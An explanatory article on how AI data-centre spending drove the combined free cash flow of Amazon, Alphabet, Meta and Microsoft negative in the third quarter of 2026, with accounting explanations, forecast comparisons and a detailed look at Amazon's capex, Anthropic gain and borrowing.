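# The fall in Big Tech's free cash flow under AI capital spending in 2026

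## What free cash flow measures, and why Big Tech used to have so much of it

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus the cash it pays for property and equipment. Investors use it as a rough gauge of how much a company could return to shareholders or put towards its debts without raising new money. In the third quarter of 2026 (July to September), the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was about minus $26 billion, largely because of their spending on data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). Analysts had forecast in May that it would be about $4 billion, and it had averaged $45 billion a quarter since the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the Financial Times' *Big Tech's $725bn AI spending spree sends free cash flow to a decade low*.

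Amazon accounted for most of the outflow. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a round-up for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, put Amazon's free cash flow at minus $33.5 billion, Alphabet's (the owner of Google) at minus $9.1 billion and Meta's (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) at minus $2.1 billion. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion. The industry calls these four companies hyperscalers because they run data centres on the largest scale, and often counts Oracle, which sells database software and cloud computing, as a fifth.

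### The formula

Operating cash flow is what remains of customers' payments after a company has paid its suppliers, staff, taxes and interest. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last for years, such as buildings, servers and chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the finances of the AI build-out, takes both figures from the companies' filings and subtracts one from the other:

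**Free cash flow = operating cash flow − cash capital expenditure**

In the second quarter of 2026, for instance, Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $45.4 billion. It spent $54.2 billion on property and equipment and received $1.1 billion from equipment sales and incentives, which it subtracts from capex. Its free cash flow was therefore about minus $7.7 billion.

A company with negative free cash flow covers the shortfall by drawing on its savings, borrowing, or selling new shares. This need not be a sign of distress. Meta still held more than $82 billion in cash and securities when its free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). But savings run out, lenders charge interest, and new shares reduce existing owners' share of the company.

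### Why profit and cash diverge

All four companies reported a profit in the third quarter. To see how a profitable company can be short of cash, take an invented one whose operations bring in $10 billion a year. It buys $12 billion of servers, pays for them at once, and expects them to last six years. Accountants do not charge the whole $12 billion against the first year's profit. They spread it over the six years in which the servers will be in use, at $2 billion a year, and call the yearly charge depreciation. Leaving tax aside, the company's results look like this:

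| $ billion | Operating cash flow | Paid for servers | Free cash flow | Depreciation | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 12 | −2 | 2 | 8 |
| Each of years 2 to 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| All six years | 60 | 12 | 48 | 12 | 48 |

Over the full life of the servers the two measures agree. In the first year they are $10 billion apart.

The gap lasts longer if the company keeps buying. Suppose it spends another $12 billion every year and earns nothing extra from the new machines. Free cash flow is minus $2 billion a year from the start. Profit falls slowly because each purchase adds only $2 billion to the yearly charge. Profit is $8 billion in the first year and $6 billion in the second, and doesn't become a loss until the sixth. So early in a building boom, profit is a poor guide to whether the equipment is paying for itself. Profit also depends on a guess about how long servers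 last. If they lasted only four years, the yearly charge for each purchase would be $3 billion, but the cash paid would still be $12 billion.

Real accounts contain other gaps between profit and cash. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon had net income of $62.6 billion but free cash flow of minus $7.7 billion. Most of that profit, $53.4 billion before tax, was non-operating income that brought no cash into the business. Subtracting it and adding back $20.0 billion of depreciation and similar charges, $17.7 billion of tax not yet due and $6.0 billion of pay in shares gives $53.0 billion. Working capital, the money tied up in inventory and unpaid bills, took up $7.6 billion of that, leaving operating cash flow of $45.4 billion. Amazon spent more than that on equipment, which made its free cash flow negative.

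Amazon's third quarter is a clearer example because operating profit excludes gains on investments. Amazon (2026) announced an operating profit of $28.1 billion and the highest operating margin in its history, but the company paid out $33.5 billion more cash than it took in that quarter.

In Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2004, founder Jeff Bezos named free cash flow per share as the company's ultimate financial measure, ahead of earnings. He reasoned that a share is worth the present value of future cash flows, and that earnings do not translate directly into cash. He added that a company can harm its shareholders by growing its earnings if the growth takes more capital than the resulting cash is worth.

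### What companies may leave out

Standard accounting rules do not define free cash flow, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) permits companies to publish it. The SEC's staff guidance, *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), describes the usual formula but warns that the measure "does not have a uniform definition". The guidance also tells companies not to present free cash flow as money they can spend as they like, since many have debts to repay and other obligations that the formula does not subtract.

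In practice, most large companies stay close to the formula. *Free Cash Flow Under the Microscope*, from the accounting newsletter deepquarry, examined 238 free cash flow measures that 205 S&P 500 companies published in early 2026. About half made a single adjustment to operating cash flow, usually for capex. For data centres, the important differences are in what companies count as capex, especially how they treat leases.

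A finance lease is a long lease that works much like a purchase with borrowed money. If the invented company had leased its $12 billion of servers this way, it would have had the same machines and paid little at signing. The interest in its later payments would lower operating cash flow, but accountants would record the rest, the principal, as debt repayment under financing, which the plain formula leaves out. Most of the $12 billion would therefore never reduce free cash flow.

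Meta subtracts lease principal when it calculates free cash flow, but Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle do not, according to deepquarry. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported free cash flow of $784 million. Axios' *Meta's free cash flow sinks* (2026) breaks this down into $31.86 billion from operations, less $30.12 billion for equipment and $962 million in lease payments. Under Amazon's definition, Meta could have reported about $1.7 billion, more than twice as much. Amazon's results release put its own free cash flow for 2024 at $38.2 billion, while chief executive Andy Jassy's letter to shareholders gave $36.2 billion after an adjustment for equipment leases.

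Pay in shares is a larger item at Amazon. It reduces existing shareholders' portion of the company but uses no cash, so it does not lower free cash flow. Over the twelve months to June 2026 it came to $19.3 billion. If Amazon had paid its staff that amount in cash, its free cash flow would have been about minus $27 billion instead of minus $7.6 billion. Some companies spend cash buying back shares to offset the dilution, but free cash flow excludes that spending too. Deepquarry cites Jonathan Weil of the *Wall Street Journal*, who argues that, for this reason, Meta's published figure overstates the cash it really generates.

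Capex also excludes equipment that the company has received but not yet paid for. At Amazon, the value of such equipment grew by $29.3 billion over the same twelve months. Unlike the other two items, this cost is only delayed, and it will appear in capex when Amazon pays the bills.

Christian Leuz, an accounting professor at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that many hyperscalers' real free cash flows are "probably worse than what they call their free cash flows". He cited share-based pay and leased data centres as areas where companies have discretion. Amazon's accounts support his view that the real figure is lower than the reported one, but the amounts vary widely. Amazon repaid only $1.6 billion of finance-lease principal in those twelve months, while Microsoft has taken on tens of billions of dollars in new data centre leases. Loose definitions do not explain the fall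 in 2026, because a company that applies the same generous definition every year will still report a decline when its spending rises by more than its income. If it also leases more each year, the published figures will understate that decline.

### One quarter or twelve months

Companies also report free cash flow over different periods, which are easy to mix up. *Amazon's $42.4 Billion Cash Burn Delivers Final Blow In a Rough Week* (Yildirim, 2026) compared Amazon's outflow of $42.4 billion with one of $7.5 billion "reported in the previous quarter", which reads as if $42.4 billion had gone out between July and September. Both figures are totals for the preceding twelve months, known as trailing twelve months, which Amazon puts at the top of its results. The $42.4 billion is the sum of an inflow of about $16 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and outflows of $17.2 billion, $7.7 billion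 and $33.5 billion in the next three quarters.

Adding up four quarters of free cash flow evens out the seasonal swings that some businesses have. Amazon takes in much of its cash around Christmas and pays many of the bills afterwards, so its first-quarter free cash flow tends to be weak. In the first quarter of 2025 it was negative $7.2 billion, but the full-year total was positive $11.2 billion. A twelve-month total covers every season and can be compared with the total a year earlier.

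A twelve-month total is slow to reflect changes. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $17.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but its twelve-month total was still positive, at $1.2 billion, because it included stronger quarters from 2025. The quarterly figure made Amazon's position look worse than it was, while the yearly total made it look better. The four companies' combined outflow of $26 billion covers only one quarter, so it cannot be compared with Amazon's $42.4 billion.

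### The asset-light years

From about 2010 to 2022, investors thought of these companies as "asset-light". Shay Boloor, a strategist at the research firm Futurum Equities, says in *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, Reuters) that this meant revenue could grow much faster than the need for capital. A carmaker must roughly double its factory space to sell twice as many cars. But when Google sold another search ad, or Microsoft another copy of Office, the software already existed and the extra computing cost little. Most of the added revenue became operating cash flow, and the companies spent only a modest part of that on equipment.

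Amazon, with its warehouses and thin retail margins, was a partial exception. Its cash came largely from timing, because shoppers pay when they order and Amazon pays its suppliers later. Amazon can use the money in the meantime, and the amount grows with sales. Fortune's *In defense of Amazon* (2013) quotes a commentary that said the company had earned just $1.9 billion of net income in its entire history, yet had extraordinary power to generate cash. The commentary added that it was only a slight exaggeration to say that suppliers and customers had financed the whole business.

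The companies had more cash than they could use. They kept some of it, and even in 2026, after several years of heavy spending on AI, the hyperscalers held $300 billion of net cash, according to the broker AJ Bell's *Are big technology firms spending too freely?* Much of the rest went to shareholders through dividends and, mostly, buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares so that each remaining share represents a larger part of the business. Alphabet began buying back stock in 2015 and Meta in 2017. The share of the hyperscalers' cash flow going to buybacks fell from about 43% at the start of 2023 to 16% by February 2026, according to Goldman Sachs figures in *AI Overdrive* (Cingari, 2026).

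Investors came to price the shares on the expectation that this would continue. AJ Bell calculated that the four companies' free cash flow in 2021 was equal to 3% of their market value, so investors were paying about $33 for each dollar of annual free cash flow. In 2026 the broker put the figure at 1.6%, which meant a price of more than $60. Buyers at that price will have overpaid unless free cash flow recovers and then grows well beyond its old level.

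The four companies were "asset-light" only in a relative sense, since they were building data centres throughout the period, but they spent little by present standards. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their capital spending over their whole existence at just over $2 trillion. About a quarter of that, more than $515 billion, dates from the first nine months of 2026.

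## The May 2026 forecast and what the companies reported

On 8 May 2026, about a week after the four companies published their first-quarter results, the Financial Times reported that analysts on average expected the companies' free cash flow to fall to about $4 billion in the third quarter. The companies planned to spend $725 billion on capex during the year. Estimates compiled by Visible Alpha put full-year free cash flow at its lowest level since 2014, when the companies' revenue was about a seventh of its present size.

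Analysts expected Amazon to spend about $10 billion more than it generated over the year, and Meta to burn cash in the second half. They expected Microsoft's free cash flow to turn negative in at least one quarter, and Alphabet's to stay positive for the year but fall to its lowest level in more than a decade. The newspaper gave no third-quarter figures for individual companies.

Analysts expected the companies' free cash flow to fall to $4 billion, from the usual $45 billion. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' Cash Reserve Shrinks Amid $725 Billion AI Investment* misstated this forecast, writing that free cash flow would "fall a projected $4 billion", which would have left about $41 billion.

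A forecast like this is easy to get wrong because free cash flow is the small difference between two large numbers, operating cash flow and capex. The four companies' combined operating cash flow was near $200 billion in the third quarter, and so was their combined capex. A 5% error in either one changes free cash flow by $9 billion or $10 billion, more than twice what the analysts were predicting.

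### Two other projections

Epoch AI extrapolated from past growth instead of using analysts' estimates. It added up the operating cash flow and cash capex of five companies (the four and Oracle) for each quarter from the second quarter of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. It then fitted a constant growth rate to each series, which came to about 23% a year for operating cash flow and about 70% for capex. If both continue at those rates, capex will overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and combined free cash flow will reach zero.

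At those rates, capex as a share of operating cash flow rises by 38% a year, since 1.70 ÷ 1.23 = 1.38. The time left before the two lines cross is therefore:

**Years to crossing = ln(operating cash flow ÷ capex) ÷ ln(1.38)**

A company that spends half its operating cash flow on equipment would run out of free cash flow in a little over two years, and one that spends 72% would run out in a year.

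Epoch AI also projected the trends for each company. Oracle had already crossed and Amazon was about to. Alphabet would follow around the first quarter of 2027, Meta around the third quarter of that year, and Microsoft around the third quarter of 2028.

These dates are rough. Starting the operating cash flow trend up to five quarters earlier moves the combined crossing anywhere between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter. Epoch AI calls the result a simple extrapolation. The extrapolation does not model the extra cash that the new data centres might bring in, which could delay the crossing.

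In July, Murugaboopathy and Dogra of Reuters compared the expected growth in capex and operating cash flow at the same five companies, using consensus estimates from the data company LSEG. Analysts expected annual operating cash flow to be about $340 billion higher in 2027 than in 2025 and capex to be about $534 billion higher, or $1.57 of added capex for every added dollar of operating cash flow.

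The gap between the two increases implies that the five companies' annual free cash flow would be about $194 billion lower in 2027 than in 2025. This gap is more useful than the ratio for judging when the money runs out, because a company that starts with plenty of spare cash can sustain such a ratio for years. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies other than Oracle generated $209 billion of free cash flow in the twelve months to September 2025, and Oracle was already burning cash. A fall of $194 billion would leave the five with roughly no free cash flow, so the analysts' estimates implied much the same outcome as Epoch AI's trend lines, but at a later date.

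### How the spending plans grew

Both forecasts that relied on analysts depended on capex estimates that kept rising. In January, the consensus for the five companies' 2026 capex was about $485 billion, according to Murugaboopathy and Dogra. Within weeks, four of the companies had announced plans totaling well over $600 billion, and by July the consensus for all five had reached about $730 billion.

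The table shows what the companies told investors they expected to spend in 2026. Most of the figures come from Fitzgerald's running tally.

| $ billion | January–February | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | up to 190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | up to 145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |
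| Total, at the top of each range | 660 | 725 | 745 | 740 |

The April entries for Meta and Alphabet are inferences. The Financial Times reported that Meta had added $10 billion to its forecast, which takes the top of its range to $145 billion. Subtracting the other companies' figures from the newspaper's total of $725 billion leaves $190 billion for Alphabet.

Microsoft made the largest change. Analysts had expected it to spend $154.6 billion in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but in April the company said it would spend $190 billion. About $25 billion of that was due to higher prices for memory chips and other components, so part of the increase would buy no additional computing power.

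Microsoft's apparent cut in July came mostly from an accounting change. On its results call, Microsoft (2026) said it would assume its data centres last 25 years instead of 15. Under the accounting rules, more of its future data centre leases will count as operating leases, which Microsoft leaves out of capex, and fewer as finance leases, which it includes. The company said its investment plans for the year were otherwise unchanged. Without the accounting change, the July total would have been about $760 billion. The $5 billion cut in October reflected a real delay, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

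Amazon's $220 billion is 72% more than its 2025 figure of $128 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That increase is very close to the growth rate in Epoch AI's trend.

The totals mix several definitions of capital spending. Amazon's figure is cash spending. Microsoft also counts the full value of a finance lease when the lease begins, although it pays little then. *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Meta's guidance includes principal repayments on finance leases. So the $740 billion is a reasonable guide to the scale of the build-out, but the companies won't pay all of it in cash in 2026.

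### The third-quarter results

The next table uses cash figures only. The last two columns compare each company's free cash flow with the same quarter of 2025.

| $ billion | Operating cash flow | Cash capex | Free cash flow | Free cash flow, Q3 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | 1.3 | −34.8 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 24.4 | −33.5 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 10.6 | −12.7 |
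| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 | 25.7 | −7.1 |
| **The four** | **175.5** | **201.6** | **−26.1** | **62.0** | **−88.1** |

Microsoft gave its figures for the quarter in its *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and Alphabet stated its outflow on its earnings call. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capex equalled 121% of its operating cash flow. Meta's figures come from 王.

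Amazon's operating cash flow and capex in the table come from 董's *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The figures are consistent with Amazon's own twelve-month free cash flow totals, which fell from minus $7.6 billion in June to minus $42.4 billion in September. The total would fall by that amount if an outflow of $33.5 billion replaced an inflow of about $1.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

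Of the other year-earlier figures, Meta's comes from 王 and Microsoft's comes from VectorShift's summary of Microsoft's results. Alphabet's $24.4 billion is the combined total implied by Fitzgerald's figures minus the other companies' amounts.

The change was sudden. In the same quarter of 2025, the four companies generated $62 billion of free cash flow, well above their post-pandemic average. Amazon has by far the largest outflow in 2026, but it had generated hardly any free cash flow a year earlier. Alphabet's free cash flow fell by nearly as much as Amazon's, from more than $24 billion.

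### How the forecasts did

The analysts the Financial Times cited in May correctly predicted that the companies' free cash flow would collapse, but their third-quarter forecast was about $30 billion too high. Amazon accounted for most of the difference. According to 董, the Bloomberg consensus just before Amazon's October results was that the company would burn $7.7 billion in the quarter. It burned $33.5 billion. If Amazon had matched that estimate, the four companies' combined free cash flow would have been about minus $0.3 billion, only about $4 billion below the May forecast.

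The October estimate is not the one analysts held in May, but the May figures support the same conclusion. In May, analysts expected Amazon to burn $10 billion over the whole year. It had already burned $17.2 billion in the first quarter, so they must have expected it to generate about $7 billion in free cash flow over the remaining three. Instead, it burned $41.2 billion in the second and third quarters alone.

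Timing may explain some of the miss. 董 calculates that Amazon's unchanged plan of $220 billion leaves about $48 billion for the fourth quarter, compared with the $75.9 billion it spent in the third. If Amazon keeps to the plan, it spent some of the money earlier than analysts had assumed. But higher spending plans must also have contributed, since Amazon and Alphabet together added about $35 billion to their 2026 guidance after the May forecast.

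The forecasts for the full year remain open until the companies report their fourth quarters, though some already look wrong:

- **Amazon** burned $58.4 billion in the first nine months. To finish the year at minus $10 billion, it would need to take in about $48 billion in the fourth quarter, three times as much as in the same quarter of 2025.
- **Alphabet** will struggle to stay positive for the year. It burned $5.9 billion in the second quarter, according to The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026), and $9.1 billion in the third. Its guidance implies capex of $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth. Even at the bottom of that range, operating cash flow would have to rise by about half from the third quarter to cover it.
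- **Meta** has burned cash in the second half so far, as analysts expected. Its guidance leaves at least $49 billion of capex for the fourth quarter, against operating cash flow of $32.8 billion in the third, so a larger outflow is likely.
- **Microsoft** has not yet had the negative quarter that analysts predicted, but the last quarter of 2026 could be close. Its plan of $170 billion leaves about $52 billion of capex, including leases. If the cash share of that is the same as in the third quarter, Microsoft will pay out about $45 billion. Its operating cash flow in the last quarter of 2025 was $35.8 billion, and growth of 29%, as in the third quarter, would bring it to about $46 billion.

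Microsoft said in July that it expected positive free cash flow for its fiscal year to June 2027 as a whole, so one quarter could still be negative.

Epoch AI's date for the five companies combined held up well. In the second quarter, the four had about $7 billion of free cash flow between them. Oracle burned $23.7 billion in its fiscal year to May, or about $6 billion a quarter on average, so the five were probably already close to zero. By the third quarter they were far below it. The dates for individual companies did less well:

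| Company | Epoch AI's crossing date | Free cash flow up to the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | Negative in the fiscal year to May |
| Amazon | About mid-2026 | Negative in all three quarters of 2026 |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | Negative from the second quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Still positive |

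Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative three quarters earlier than forecast, and Meta's four quarters earlier. A single negative quarter is weaker evidence than a crossing of trend lines, because one-off payments can cause it. Alphabet's third quarter included a $5.2 billion European Union fine, but its free cash flow would have been negative by almost $4 billion even without the fine, and it was also negative in the previous quarter.

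The case against Epoch AI's date for Meta is weaker. Meta's outflow was only $2.1 billion, and that figure includes lease principal payments, which Epoch AI does not subtract. If those payments were about the same as in the second quarter, Meta's outflow by Epoch AI's measure was closer to $1 billion, or about 3% of its operating cash flow. Fourth-quarter results will be a better test of the forecast.

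The Reuters projection runs to 2027, so it is too early to judge, but Amazon is well above the projected ratio of added capex to added operating cash flow. Amazon's third-quarter release shows that its twelve-month operating cash flow rose by $37.6 billion from a year earlier, to $168.3 billion, while its net spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion. Amazon therefore added $2.52 of capex for each added dollar of operating cash flow. The same calculation for Microsoft, the healthiest of the four, gives about $1.55 for the third quarter alone, almost exactly the average that analysts expected for the five companies. Microsoft's free cash flow stayed positive because it was higher to begin with.

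### Why the twelve-month total was still positive

Over the twelve months to September 2026, the four companies still had free cash flow of $62.4 billion, according to Fitzgerald. The figure had been $150.6 billion three months earlier and $209.1 billion a year earlier.

The four-quarter total remained positive because the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026 together contributed about $82 billion. The second quarter of 2026 added about $7 billion, and the third reduced the total by $26 billion. The total fell by $88 billion in a single quarter because that $26 billion outflow replaced the $62 billion inflow from the third quarter of 2025.

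Amazon's position also pulls the total down a long way. Without it, the other three companies had about $105 billion between them.

The two better quarters will drop out of the total by March 2027. The two that remain, the second and third quarters of 2026, add up to minus $19 billion. Unless the companies generate at least $19 billion of free cash flow over the following six months, their twelve-month total will be negative. Their guidance implies capex of $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, about as much as they spent in the third.

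## Amazon: the largest spender and the largest outflow

Amazon's free cash flow had been shrinking for almost two years before it fell sharply in the third quarter of 2026. It was $47.7 billion over the twelve months to September 2024, according to figures Amazon (2025) published a year later, and minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026. Operating cash flow rose by half over those two years, but spending on property and equipment more than tripled.

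The table follows both through Amazon's quarterly releases. Spending is net of what Amazon received from equipment sales and incentives.

| Twelve months to ($ billion) | Operating cash flow | Net spending on property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 112.7 | 65.0 | 47.7 |
| December 2024 | 115.9 | 77.7 | 38.2 |
| March 2025 | 113.9 | 88.0 | 25.9 |
| June 2025 | 121.1 | 103.0 | 18.2 |
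| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

Amazon's free cash flow fell 95%, from $25.9 billion in the year to March 2025 to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026 (Amazon, 2026). This widely quoted fall covers twelve months, not just the first quarter of 2026, when free cash flow was negative $17.2 billion.

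Over the year to March 2026, Amazon's operating cash flow rose by $34.6 billion and its net spending by $59.3 billion, so free cash flow fell by $24.7 billion. Over the year to September, operating cash flow rose by $37.6 billion and net spending by $94.8 billion, so free cash flow fell by $57.2 billion. Operating cash flow grew by about 30% in both periods, while spending growth rose from 67% to 82%.

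Operating cash flow might have grown faster if customers had paid sooner. In the twelve months to June 2026, unpaid bills and similar sums owed to Amazon absorbed $21.4 billion of cash, up from $4.6 billion in the previous twelve months. The growth of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing unit, is probably part of the reason, because AWS bills most business customers for computing they have already used.

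### The gain on Anthropic

Amazon's $62.6 billion profit in the second quarter of 2026 reflected $53.4 billion of non-cash income, mostly from its stake in Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models (Amazon, 2026). Amazon records any rise in the stake's estimated value as income, even if it hasn't sold any of the stake.

Amazon had booked smaller gains on Anthropic earlier: $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Over the twelve months to June 2026, it deducted $79.8 billion of non-operating income when calculating its operating cash flow. For comparison, Amazon has invested about $18 billion of cash in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more, according to *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026).

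*Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) recommends judging the second quarter by operating income, which excludes the gain. Operating income rose 43% to $27.5 billion, 15.6% more than analysts had expected. The gain also distorted forecasts. After the results, analysts raised their estimates of Amazon's 2026 earnings per share by 42%, but of its operating income by only 5%.

In the third quarter, operating income rose by $10.7 billion from a year earlier, but net income fell from $21.2 billion to $20.7 billion because the 2025 figure had included the $9.5 billion gain.

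Anthropic pays Amazon as a customer. Herrera, citing the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, reports that it has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. That averages about $11 billion a year, or 6% of AWS's current annual revenue. These payments raise Amazon's operating cash flow and therefore its free cash flow. The cash Amazon invests in Anthropic isn't deducted from free cash flow because it doesn't count as capex.

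### Why the third quarter was so much worse

Amazon paid $77.3 billion for property and equipment in the third quarter, more than twice the $35.1 billion it paid a year earlier. After subtracting proceeds from equipment sales and incentives, it spent $75.9 billion. Operating cash flow grew by 19%, from $35.5 billion to $42.4 billion, but did not cover this spending.

Amazon's spending plan gives a rough idea of why analysts forecast an outflow of only $7.7 billion. The company had spent about $96 billion by the end of June and planned to spend $220 billion for the year, which left $124 billion, or $62 billion a quarter if spread evenly. It spent $14 billion more than that in the third quarter. If analysts assumed an even split, the extra spending explains a little over half of their $26 billion miss, and they must have overestimated operating cash flow by the other $12 billion.

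Analysts had underestimated Amazon's spending before. Second-quarter purchases were 9.1% above the consensus, and analysts responded by raising their third-quarter estimates by 8.7%, according to Sapariya and colleagues. Some of the later jump was probably payment for equipment that had already arrived, since Amazon's unpaid equipment bills had grown by $29.3 billion in the year to June.

The timing of Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale for Prime subscribers, also made the quarter look worse. In 2025 all of it fell in the third quarter, but in 2026 Amazon moved it to the second quarter in most large countries. Amazon says third-quarter sales growth would have been about four percentage points higher without the move. That corresponds to $6 billion to $7 billion of sales.

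Amazon collects from shoppers before it pays suppliers, so a sale late in the second quarter brings in cash before the end of June and pushes many of the supplier payments into the third quarter. Consistent with this, operating cash flow grew by 40% in the second quarter and 19% in the third, or 29% for the two together. If it had grown by 29% in each, about $3.4 billion would have moved from the second quarter to the third. This is a rough estimate, since Amazon's growth varies from quarter to quarter for other reasons, but it suggests that the outflow would still have been about $30 billion if Prime Day had not moved.

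The move also affects the twelve-month totals. In most large countries, the year to June 2026 included two Prime Days, while the year to September included one. The extra Prime Day made June's figure of minus $7.6 billion somewhat better, and its absence from the September total explains a small part of the drop to minus $42.4 billion.

### What the money buys

Most of Amazon's capital spending goes to AWS. Fitzgerald puts AWS's capex at $51.1 billion in the third quarter, double the year-earlier figure, out of a company total of $78.7 billion including finance leases. He gives AWS's share as 73%, but his dollar figures give 65%. Both shares are well above the 44% he gives as the ten-year trend.

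AWS spends the money on data centres, networking equipment and chips, many of which Amazon designs itself. Its Trainium chips train and run AI models, and its Graviton chips are general-purpose processors. In April, Amazon said it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous twelve months, over half of them Trainium, and that it would deploy more than a million Nvidia processors starting in 2026.

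The largest users of Amazon's Trainium chips are AI developers. Anthropic will secure up to five gigawatts of capacity (data centres are measured by the electricity they draw), and OpenAI has committed to about two gigawatts, starting in 2027. By July the chip business had passed $25 billion in annualized revenue. Amazon has so far offered Trainium only through its own cloud, AWS, but chief executive Andy Jassy told investors in October that it intends to offer the chips elsewhere in late 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's account of the call. Depending on the terms, that could bring in revenue without Amazon having to build the surrounding data centres.

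On the same call, Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That comes to roughly 2.25 million a year, only slightly more than the 2.1 million it reported in April, although its quarterly spending has risen by about three-quarters since then. The two counts may not match exactly, because Amazon can receive chips long before it installs them. Still, much of the extra money seems to be going on more expensive chips, or on buildings and equipment for later use, rather than on installing chips faster.

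Higher prices played a part. Jassy named the cost of memory chips as the main reason Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan by $20 billion in July (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon to boost spending on AI and other technology by $20 billion*). To the extent that chip prices caused the increase, Amazon is paying more for capacity it had already planned.

The rest of the budget covers projects largely unrelated to cloud computing. Amazon is building a satellite internet network, Leo, which had nearly 400 satellites in orbit by July, enough to begin service this year. It also buys robots for its warehouses. Even if AWS accounts for 73% of capex, these projects and the rest of the retail business took more than $20 billion in the third quarter, about half of the company's operating cash flow.

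### Guidance, cloud growth and the share price

Amazon (2026) announced in February that it would invest about $200 billion during the year, and Jassy cited AI, chips, robotics and satellites. In July the company raised the figure to $220 billion, well above the $206.1 billion analysts had expected. In October it kept its 2026 figure and said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

Amazon says it is spending so much because it can't keep up with demand. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reported that customers had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027. Jassy said in July that even $220 billion would not buy enough capacity to serve everyone in 2026, and that he expected the same in 2027. AWS's backlog, the value of services that customers have contracted for but not yet received, reached $578 billion by the October results, more than double the figure a year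 earlier.

AWS's growth supports him so far:

| Quarter | AWS sales ($ billion) | Growth from a year earlier | AWS operating income ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 35.6 | 24% | 12.5 |
| First quarter 2026 | 37.6 | 28% | 14.2 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 42.2 | 37% | 16.6 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 46.0 | 39% | 17.8 |

In the third quarter AWS produced 23% of Amazon's sales and 63% of its operating income. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years of 40% growth would raise its annualized revenue from the current $184 billion to about $360 billion. Operating income is not enough to judge whether that revenue would repay the investment, because it includes only the depreciation on equipment already in use, and much of what Amazon has bought is not yet running.

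Amazon's shares rose after one of its last two sets of results and fell after the other. In July, the company raised its spending plan by 10% and the shares rose more than 9% in after-hours trading. Sapariya and colleagues thought the market was willing to overlook the higher spending because cloud growth was accelerating. In October, cloud growth accelerated again and the spending plan did not change, but the shares fell 5% to 7% after hours.

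The cash outflow is the obvious difference, and D'Innocenzio gives it as one reason for the fall in the share price. But other parts of Amazon's earnings report were also disappointing. Earnings of $1.89 a share fell short of the $1.97 analysts expected, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026), and Amazon's forecast for holiday-quarter operating profit was below estimates. Advertising, a very profitable business, grew by 12% after growing by 26% in the second quarter, though the Prime Day move probably raised second-quarter growth and lowered third-quarter growth. The share price alone therefore can't show how much investors minded the cash outflow.

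### Borrowing

"We can fund this plan," Jassy told investors on the October call. Until late 2025, Amazon had hardly needed outside funding. It raised no long-term debt in 2024 and only $0.7 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Its cash flow statements then show the proceeds of bond sales and other long-term borrowing rising sharply:

- **Fourth quarter of 2025:** $14.9 billion
- **First quarter of 2026:** $53.4 billion
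- **Second quarter of 2026:** $13.6 billion

That is $81.9 billion in nine months, during which Amazon repaid about $4 billion of older long-term debt.

Amazon raised $67.0 billion in long-term debt in the first half of 2026, and its free cash flow of minus $24.9 billion accounts for less than half of that. It also spent $39.8 billion on acquisitions, stakes in private companies and similar investments, up from $1.7 billion in the first half of 2025. Free cash flow excludes this spending. Together, the two outflows totaled $64.7 billion, nearly as much as Amazon borrowed.

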